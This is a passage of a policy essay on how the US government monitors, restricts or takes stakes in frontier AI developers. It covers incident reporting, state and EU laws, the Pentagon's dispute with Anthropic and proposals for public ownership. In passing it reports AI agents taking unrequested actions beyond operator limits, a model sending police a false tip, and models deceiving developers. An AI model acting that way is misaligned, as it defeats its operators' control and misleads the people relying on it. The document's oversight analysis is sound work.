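The task force began by telling developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. Michael took on the design of a reporting system. On 17 October Clayton said that the public wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

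By 12 November the emphasis had moved to incentives. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, summarising a Bloomberg report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says that officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says instead that the relief is for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. CNA's report of the same meeting is closer to Geller's, since it mentions protection for operators of critical infrastructure who come forward.

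The effect of relief from penalties depends on who receives it. A bank that reports an attack by somebody else's agent helps others, but it may stay silent if a regulator will fine it for weak defences. The agent's developer caused the harm, and excusing the developer too might bring in more reports but would also leave it with less reason to contain its agents.

The government already has a detailed description of what a developer should report. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so compromises the limits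 its operator has set. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, even though nobody hacked anything and the State Department processed none of them.

The definition excludes agents that misbehave because an attacker tricked them. This makes sense for researchers, because a tricked agent and a disobedient one need different fixes. Victims don't have that reason to care about the difference, and a writer in TechRadar complains that the practices offer too little to the organisations that agents break into.

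The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. Near-misses are valuable because they are more common than incidents. If, for illustration, there were 49 near-misses for every incident, a regulator that collected both would have fifty times as many cases to learn from as one that collected only incidents. It might then notice that a safeguard kept failing before the failure did any harm.

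Companies have good reason to hesitate, though. As Hoefer points out, a candid report shows what failed and what the engineers knew, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The FTC chair is a vice chair of the task force that is designing the reporting system. The Justice Department's own AI task force coordinates prosecutions and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company's lawyers will assume that anything it tells one office may reach the others.

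In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the mistake involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting victims sue. The rule should not protect a company that reported late or left out something important.

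It also matters when a reporting deadline starts. In early October, Anthropic told the police about a false tip that its model had sent them more than two months earlier. The company had detected the tip in late September, so it would have met a rule that allowed 15 days from discovery. If the clock starts at discovery, a company that hardly monitors its agents has longer to report than one that watches them closely. Regulators therefore need to require monitoring as well, and to ask for both the date of the event and the date the company noticed it.

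### Laws that bind developers

The European Union and some American states have gone beyond voluntary promises. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. States including New York and California have passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026).

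| Law | In force | When developers must report serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Since January 2026 | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1m per violation |
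| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |

Only the European fine would seriously worry a large developer. Three per cent of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 comes to about $1bn, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. European rules cover unreleased models less well, because most of the developer's duties depend on putting a model on the European market. California asks the largest developers for regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. These give the state information about internal use, which the June order largely leaves out, though the companies write the summaries.

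California's rules on incidents are much narrower than the federal definition of a control incident. They mainly cover deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The visa applications and many of the other events of 2026 would probably not count. The federal definition doesn't bind any company, and California's rules bind only the companies in that state, though many of them are there. New York will soon add a shorter deadline.

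The state laws may change. Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft, which circulated in Congress around the time of the June order, would temporarily override some of them and substitute a federal system. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, but any benefit to the public would depend on whether Congress kept the duty to report or replaced it with another voluntary framework.

### Evaluators inside the companies

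Outside experts can also work inside a company, with regular access to its unreleased models, records and staff. These embedded evaluators could see how the company uses its models internally, which officials rarely can. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In *AI #195*, a November issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi described OpenAI's evaluators as "somewhat embedded".

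The Associated Press reports that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. An evaluator who might lose access has a reason not to publish damaging findings. A government could solve much of this problem by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a fee on all frontier developers, and giving them a legal right to report dangers to a regulator. The evaluators would still need security clearances and access to trade secrets to do the job well, and each additional person with that access could leak information.

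### Choosing how to monitor

A great advantage of voluntary monitoring is speed. The June order began to take effect within weeks, and Congress did not have to agree on what a frontier model is. Companies may also be more open with officials who cannot punish them. But a company with something to hide can stay out, or leave when the tests become inconvenient. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary systems tend to become compulsory in practice, because companies that refuse face informal pressure. A developer may then have to do what officials want without a published rule to challenge in court.

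A law also binds companies that won't cooperate voluntarily, but it takes longer to pass and its definitions soon go out of date. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, for instance, becomes less useful each year as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Governments have the best case for compelling companies to disclose incidents, thefts and powerful models used only internally, because companies gain most from keeping these secret. Tests of a new model can stay more cooperative, because testers need the developer's engineers to help them get the most out of it.

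The tests are secret for good reason, because a published hacking test would give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to pass it. But Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify as a covered frontier model, and that outsiders cannot comment on the standard. Officials could keep the questions secret but publish which kinds of ability they measure and which models crossed the threshold. This would reveal little to attackers and let Congress check whether the NSA was treating companies alike.

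The choice of the NSA is harder to judge. The agency has staff who carry out cyber operations, and it can handle secrets. But because it breaks into foreign computers, it may be tempted to keep the flaws a model discovers for its own use instead of having them repaired. Foreign developers will also be reluctant to hand their models to an American spy agency. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

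The obvious civilian alternative is NIST's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), where "Super Intelligence" again just means AI. It is in poor shape. According to the Associated Press, it has $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic made $10m in sales roughly every two hours in the first nine months of 2026. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that the White House will soften its findings.

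A sensible division of work would have the NSA test models for cyber abilities and a properly funded civilian body decide how to respond to the results. The civilian body would need to pay salaries that can compete with the companies' and bar inspectors from going straight to work for a developer they have inspected. Otherwise the companies will soon know far more than their inspectors, who may come to rely on them for information and for their next jobs.

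Monitoring also creates a security risk, because a government office that holds early models, test results and lists of unrepaired software flaws would be a prime target for foreign spies. Inspectors can reduce the risk by testing models on the developer's own computers and never copying the weights. They also need to record what they find, and the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a court could later demand the data on software flaws that companies share with the government.

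Secret internal models are probably the most serious gap. If a company trains a model that greatly speeds up its research and decides not to sell it, the June order gives officials no right to see it, and the company might leave a covert project out of any voluntary report. Officials could look for outside signs, such as a data centre using far more power than the company needs to serve its customers, or a sudden jump in the quality of its products. They could detect such models more reliably if the law required companies to declare every training run above a certain size and let officials inspect the records of the data centres that hosted those runs.

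## Restricting or compelling a company without owning it

A government that knows what a frontier model can do may want to keep it from certain customers, or to make the developer supply it on terms the developer dislikes. American law offers ways to do both without buying shares in the company. In 2026 the US government used or threatened most of them against Anthropic.

### The legal instruments

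The mildest way for a government to restrict or compel a company is through a contract. An agency can specify who may use a model, for what purposes, and how much notice the company must give before withdrawing it. If the company refuses the terms, the agency can buy from another supplier.

The Defense Production Act requires a company to accept any government order it can fill, and to deliver that order before everyone else's. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, punishable by a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Act also protects a company that complies from lawsuits by customers whose orders arrive late as a result. Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years.

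The act works best for goods that a company already makes. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. No court has settled whether officials could use the act to demand an AI model without its usual limits. The developer would argue that the limits are part of its regular terms, and that a model retrained to ignore them is a new product. Officials would reply that they want the model already on sale, without one clause of the contract. Their case would be fairly good if the contract were the only obstacle, but much weaker if the company had to retrain the model.

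The government can also exclude a supplier from its purchases as a "supply-chain risk". One law that allows this, section 3252, grew out of worries in Congress in 2010 that a globalised computer industry left the Pentagon open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a company, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress.

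A second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), has a broader definition. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" later largely determined how Anthropic fared in court.

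Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled technology leaves the country. Giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, but a company may need a licence before it shows a controlled design to an engineer on a work visa. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most export decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so companies have fewer grounds to contest them.

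In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule. Weights are a file, so restricting their export is much like restricting the export of blueprints. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so officials have a harder legal case for restricting that kind of use.

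### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200m. Throughout this time Anthropic's terms prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human making the decision. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

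In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should hold a veto. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI.

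Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

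Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. A supplier can be both, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that depends on it. But section 3252 concerns sabotage, and it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to supply more software.

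Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted a directive on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act in favour of something more dramatic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, NASA and the State Department were cutting off Claude.

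Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, finished a four-page memorandum on the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under both laws the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, which some accounts give as the date of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

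### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress sends challenges under FASCSA to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while challenges to section 3252 start in a district court. It filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on 8 April, after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court supervision of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

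The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
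| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Was the ban punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from a contract dispute |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The government's best argument was that soldiers may die if a model refuses an instruction during an operation, and nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label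 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did not matter. They ruled that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product, in the sense of the 2018 law, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Judge Lin's order. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The complaint about a military operation rested on a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. The Pentagon had also warned in its memorandum that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a battle. But the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, cannot see what users ask it, and can change it only by supplying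 a new model, which the Pentagon tests first. The government dropped its claim of a back door during the case.

The appeals court still thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could shape future versions, which is true of every AI developer. National Law Review points out that the same reading would cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or one that sends out updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that the law uses "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so it should mean something similarly deceptive.

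The different wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about intent, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Judge Lin relied on the officials' words, including Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance" and a memorandum that counted hostility in the press as part of the risk. She also found no sign that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic until the quarrel became public. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the new factor was its refusal to accept a contract term.

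The courts may have reached different conclusions partly because they were judging measures of different scope. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to remove Anthropic from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, which a contract dispute can explain. A contract dispute is a much weaker explanation for making the housing finance regulator stop using Claude, or for barring a company that sells boots to the army from using it to write advertisements. Judge Lin found no legal basis for that wider boycott, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do.

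Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that her decision underrates the uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere. It would also justify excluding Claude from contractors' weapons software, where the model would have remained if the Pentagon had only ended its own contract. But both laws require officials to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, and officials never recorded which ones they had considered.

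Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former security officials who had served under both parties supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the decision had come first and the reasons afterwards, and that no developer could promise safe products if a safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a ban. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

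For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while the rest of the government may use Anthropic's products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban as fully in force despite the California ruling.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, senior White House officials held friendly talks with Amodei about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is strong at cyber defence, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. In November the administration was reportedly planning to promote Anthropic abroad as a national champion, a company that a government backs in foreign markets. One part of the government would then be recommending Anthropic to foreign buyers after another part had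 called it a danger to national security.

### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government used export law against two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because officials feared that users could get past their safeguards. Anthropic then shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

An order against exports can leave a company little choice but to switch its model off, because of the rule on deemed exports. A company that sells a model over the internet usually knows a customer's payment details and rough location but not their citizenship, so it can't tell a French student in Boston from an American one. A business customer may have thousands of employees of many nationalities using one account, and the developer's own researchers may include foreigners who need a licence to work on the model. Checking all these people would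 take months, which is too long if the company must obey at once and its staff could face prison for a mistake.

Customers in allied countries lost the models along with everyone else. Hospitals and banks there that had built Claude into their work learned that officials in Washington could cut off their access overnight, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The government later lifted the restriction, but a foreign customer who has lost a model once will want a second supplier, and may choose a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

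Officials had a reasonable case for acting fast, because if a way past a model's safeguards spreads, anyone can use the model for whatever the safeguards were meant to prevent. They also could not publish their evidence without helping people to exploit the weakness. But nationality was a poor guide to the danger, because an American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign one. If the safeguards really had failed, the right remedy was to withhold the model from everyone until the company repaired them. Anthropic's shutdown achieved that, though an export order was an indirect way for officials to request it.

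A power to suspend any dangerous model, at home as well as abroad, would fit the problem better. Officials could then tell the company what to fix and lift the suspension once tests showed the fix worked. The voluntary arrangement that lets officials see models before release does not give them this power.

### Acting fast and explaining later

Both cases show that a government can restrict a company much faster than anyone can check whether it was right to do so. The president's directive of 27 February reached agencies within hours. Judge Lin took a month to suspend it and six months to rule on it. In that first month, contractors were looking for ways to drop Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

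Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical, and noted that investors' valuation of the company had reportedly passed $900bn since the ban. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it far higher. Government business was evidently too small a part of its sales for a ban to cripple it, and a company may not give in to a threat it can survive. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in, whatever the legal merits.

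Officials may be right even if their written justification is short, since a real emergency leaves little time for writing. But such an emergency usually produces other evidence, such as an intelligence report or a failed test. In the Pentagon's case, the official record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced one.

### The limits of compelling people

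The Defense Production Act was the only instrument that might have given the Pentagon the unrestricted Claude it asked for. The act would have been easy to apply to the version the Pentagon already had, Claude Gov, which was the model for national security customers. Claude Gov ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach, and the company had no technical means to enforce its two restrictions there, so the president would mainly have been cancelling a promise to observe them.

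It is harder to compel a company to build a better model. The president can use his priority powers to put a government order ahead of others, but those powers do not cover employment contracts, so he cannot make an engineer stay to fill it. Training a frontier model also depends on hundreds of judgements about data, methods and failures. The results often disappoint even when everyone is trying, so an official would struggle to tell reluctant work from bad luck. Researchers who object can leave for a rival. Many employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic, including OpenAI and Google staff who filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit.

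If a government forced a company to hand over a model, the model would soon be outdated because it would not improve after delivery. If frontier models kept improving at their recent pace on Epoch AI's index, the government's copy would be about 7 points behind the frontier after six months, nearly as far as the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones in May 2026. Compulsion could therefore make sense in a war that officials expect to be short, or for a task that the current model can already do, but to get the next model the government would need the company's researchers to want to build it.

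### Choosing an instrument

Before using each instrument, officials can check whether the law clearly allows it, whether they can undo it, whether it affects only its target, and whether people will still work with them afterwards.

| Instrument | Legal footing | Reversibility | Precision | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Strong | High: either side can renegotiate | High | Good, since the company agreed |
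| Supply-chain designation | Strong against sabotage, disputed against a supplier's usage limits | Low once contractors have switched | Medium: shared software is hard to separate | Poor, and other developers notice |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Strong for existing products, untested for a retrained model | Medium: officials can withdraw it but customers have already waited | High on paper | Poor where the work needs willing experts |
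| Export controls | Strong for chips and weights, weaker for online use | High in law, lower in foreign customers' trust | Low for online models | Poor with allies |

Officials need to take the most care over the legal basis for an order when they are in a hurry. Before announcing it, they should write down the danger, the evidence and the milder measures they rejected. If there is no time, they can issue a temporary order that lapses after, say, 14 days unless they produce these reasons. If the government loses in court, its effort is wasted. Even if it wins, relying on a very broad reading of the law may lead suppliers to raise their prices to cover the risk of a ban.

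Officials judging whether an order can be reversed should consider what customers will do while it lasts. The Californian injunction restored Anthropic's legal position, but it could not bring back a partner that had already moved to a competitor. Suspending a single feature or a group of risky accounts is easier to undo than a general ban, because most customers don't have to look for another supplier.

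An order is precise if it applies to the people or uses that cause the danger and few others. Contractors are struggling to tell what the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic covers. It applies to products they use "as part of the performance of" a contract, and National Law Review raises the question of whether that includes an accounting tool built on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Officials could prevent much of this by publishing examples of what a ban does not cover.

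The effect on cooperation matters most when the government will need the same company again. The previous year's agreement, the talks about Mythos and the reported plan to promote Anthropic abroad all suggest that the government will need Anthropic again. Developers choose how much to tell officials about dangerous abilities and near-misses, and a company that has seen a rival banned for its usage limits may set fewer limits or discuss fewer problems. The Pentagon could have given up a model it admired without losing Anthropic's help with the next one. It could have ended its own contract in February, given its contractors a deadline to remove Claude from weapons and intelligence systems, and bought from a competitor that accepted its terms.

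## Taking a share or taking over the company

A government that owns part of an AI company can influence it without issuing orders that a court may overturn. The kind of shares it holds matters as much as the number, because some carry a veto and others carry no vote.

### What each form of ownership gives the state

| Form | What the state gets | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
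| Warrant | The right to buy shares later at a price fixed now | Nothing until it buys |
| Non-voting shares | Dividends and any rise in value | Nothing |
| Golden share | A veto over decisions listed in advance | Stop the release, if releases are on the list |
| Voting shares with board seats | Inside information and a minority of the votes | Object, and probably lose the vote |
| Majority of the votes | The choice of directors, who choose the chief executive | Hold it back, though other shareholders may sue |
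| Full nationalisation | Everything the company owns and owes | Anything the law allows |

A warrant lets a government buy a company's shares later at a fixed price, so it can profit if the shares rise above that price without paying for them now. In 2025 the US Department of Energy let Lithium Americas, which develops lithium deposits, postpone payments on a loan in return for warrants for 5% of the company, according to CBS News.

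A golden share fits the aim of safety better than any other small holding, because it gives officials a veto and hardly any money. Adam Thierer notes in an article for the R Street Institute that the government has already used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI company could cover the release of new models, the largest training runs and any transfer of weights abroad. However, a veto can't make a company repair its safeguards or spend more on security, and officials can only block plans they know about. The Illinois case also shows that a veto granted for national security can easily end up protecting local jobs.

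A director appointed by the government would learn of a secret model much sooner than an outside inspector. But American company law requires directors to be loyal to the company, so a director who passed its secrets to an intelligence agency could face a lawsuit. The conflict would be milder at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google, because the first two are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit.

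Buying a majority of the shares in OpenAI or Anthropic might not give a government control of the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's board. Anthropic designed a trust, independent of its investors, to choose most of its directors. A government that bought 51% of the ordinary shares in either company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but could not dismiss the chief executive without changing these arrangements.

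### The shares Washington already holds

Intel is by far the largest American case. In August 2025 President Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about 10% of the company. The government paid $8.9bn, using grants it had already promised Intel, as Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* points out. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it has almost no formal control. It has more informal influence, because the chief executive knows that the president has already called for his resignation once.

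The investment has made a lot of money on paper. The shares peaked at $61bn and were worth about $41bn in late October 2026, according to Mint, which counted 43 deals for shares or warrants in Trump's second term. Those deals include 14 in chips, at least 16 in minerals and other materials, and nine in quantum computing. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates total spending at around $30bn, three times another think tank's February estimate. Jonathan Hillman, a fellow at the council, complained that the portfolio had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Many of the deals rest on legal powers that nobody has tested in court.

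Trump has talked about adding Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, to the government's holdings. On 23 November he told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He then told the New York Post it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. A president who decides what the government buys, which chips a company may export and who gets federal contracts still shouldn't own that company's shares.

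The government can also collect money without owning part of a company. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes a cut of Nvidia's sales of certain AI chips to China. Mint estimates this cut at 15–20%.

### The 5% and 50% proposals

OpenAI itself proposed that the government should own part of the company. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that OpenAI had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year when Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June 2026. OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which could pay dividends to American households. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible partners, but Anthropic was staying out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Later in June, Trump said such stakes would make the American public rich, as Hale (2026) reported in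 *'It would make 'em rich'*.

In July the Financial Times reported that the proposed stake was 5%. Sam Altman suggested that other leading developers should give as much. Deutscher (2026) noted in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the plan may need an act of Congress. By early December no frontier developer had handed over any shares.

A company has reasons to give the government a 5% stake while the public is turning against AI. The gift would make the government a partner with a share of the profits, so officials may hesitate to restrict the company's products. Competitors that gave nothing might wonder whether the government would treat them fairly.

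The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June, would go much further, taking half the shares of the largest American AI companies in a one-off levy. According to *Nazionalizzare metà delle big IA, due americani su tre sono d’accordo* (2026), a seven-member board nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would run the fund and vote on company decisions that affect public welfare. Reason adds that the government would get seats on the companies' boards and could block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7tn. That implies the companies are worth $14tn in all, about five times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of the fund's value would have to come from much larger businesses such as Google.

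The two plans could pay very different amounts. A fund with 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would hold about $144bn at early December values. If it paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive $17 a year. Sanders's fund would pay each American about $820 on the same terms. Even so, Trump said in June that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics.

The plans differ even more in who would control the companies. Donated shares without votes would leave the companies in charge, while Sanders wants the fund to overrule them. His board would face the usual conflict between profit and safety. The Windfall Trust, a research group cited in Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*, also points to a conflict between earning the best return and building national AI capacity, since the best investment may be a foreign company.

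Anthropic's own public benefit fund would not be a step towards public ownership, because the state would get no vote, no income and no say in who benefits. The company announced before its November share sale that it would put 5% of its shares into the fund. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rose above a baseline, according to The National. The fund, which needs shareholders' approval, would belong entirely to Anthropic and could give money to charities or directly to groups of people.

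### The law of a takeover

A US president cannot nationalise a company just because he thinks the country needs it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power to do this. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

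Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman's position was weak because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who seized OpenAI today would face a similar problem, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

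Some narrower powers remain. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a president can take over a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. He must pay for it. No court has decided whether the section covers AI, and a law about physical facilities fits a frontier developer poorly. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power, so a president who seized the company's own premises would get mostly offices.

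If Congress did pass a law, the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay the owners "just compensation". This normally means the market price on the day of the taking. Congress can't fix a lower figure, because the Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893) that judges must decide what compensation is just.

Sanders calls the transfer a tax to avoid this rule, since governments don't compensate taxpayers. Opponents would argue in court that taking half the shares of a few chosen companies is a seizure, not a tax. They would also argue that the levy is one of the property taxes that the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population, which would be absurd for a levy on AI companies. The plan would face years of litigation, and no precedent closely resembles it.

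### The railways and the atom

The US government took over the railways in December 1917, after wartime traffic had jammed the eastern ports. President Wilson acted under a law Congress had passed in August 1916. He took control of the lines but left the owners their shares. Congress then promised to pay the companies a yearly rent, roughly $900m in all, equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and to return the property in good condition.

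Government managers pooled the wagons, cut duplicate services and raised wages. The railways kept running, but their income did not cover the rent and other costs, and the government lost more than $1bn, over 1% of annual national output at the time. The railway unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress refused and returned the lines on 1 March 1920.

In a short emergency, renting an AI company would be a cheaper way to control it than buying it, and the law could set an end date from the start. But the railway formula would not work, because Anthropic has grown so fast that its average income over three years would be a tiny fraction of what its owners could now expect to earn. Courts would probably demand much more. If they allowed the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic a 6% return on the companies' present value, the rent would be about $170bn a year.

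The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. It also abolished private patents on atomic weapons. People who lost patents or material could claim compensation, but the government had little to pay for because it had already financed the bomb and owned the factories that made it. Congress ended the monopoly in stages, letting private companies own reactors under licence in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964.

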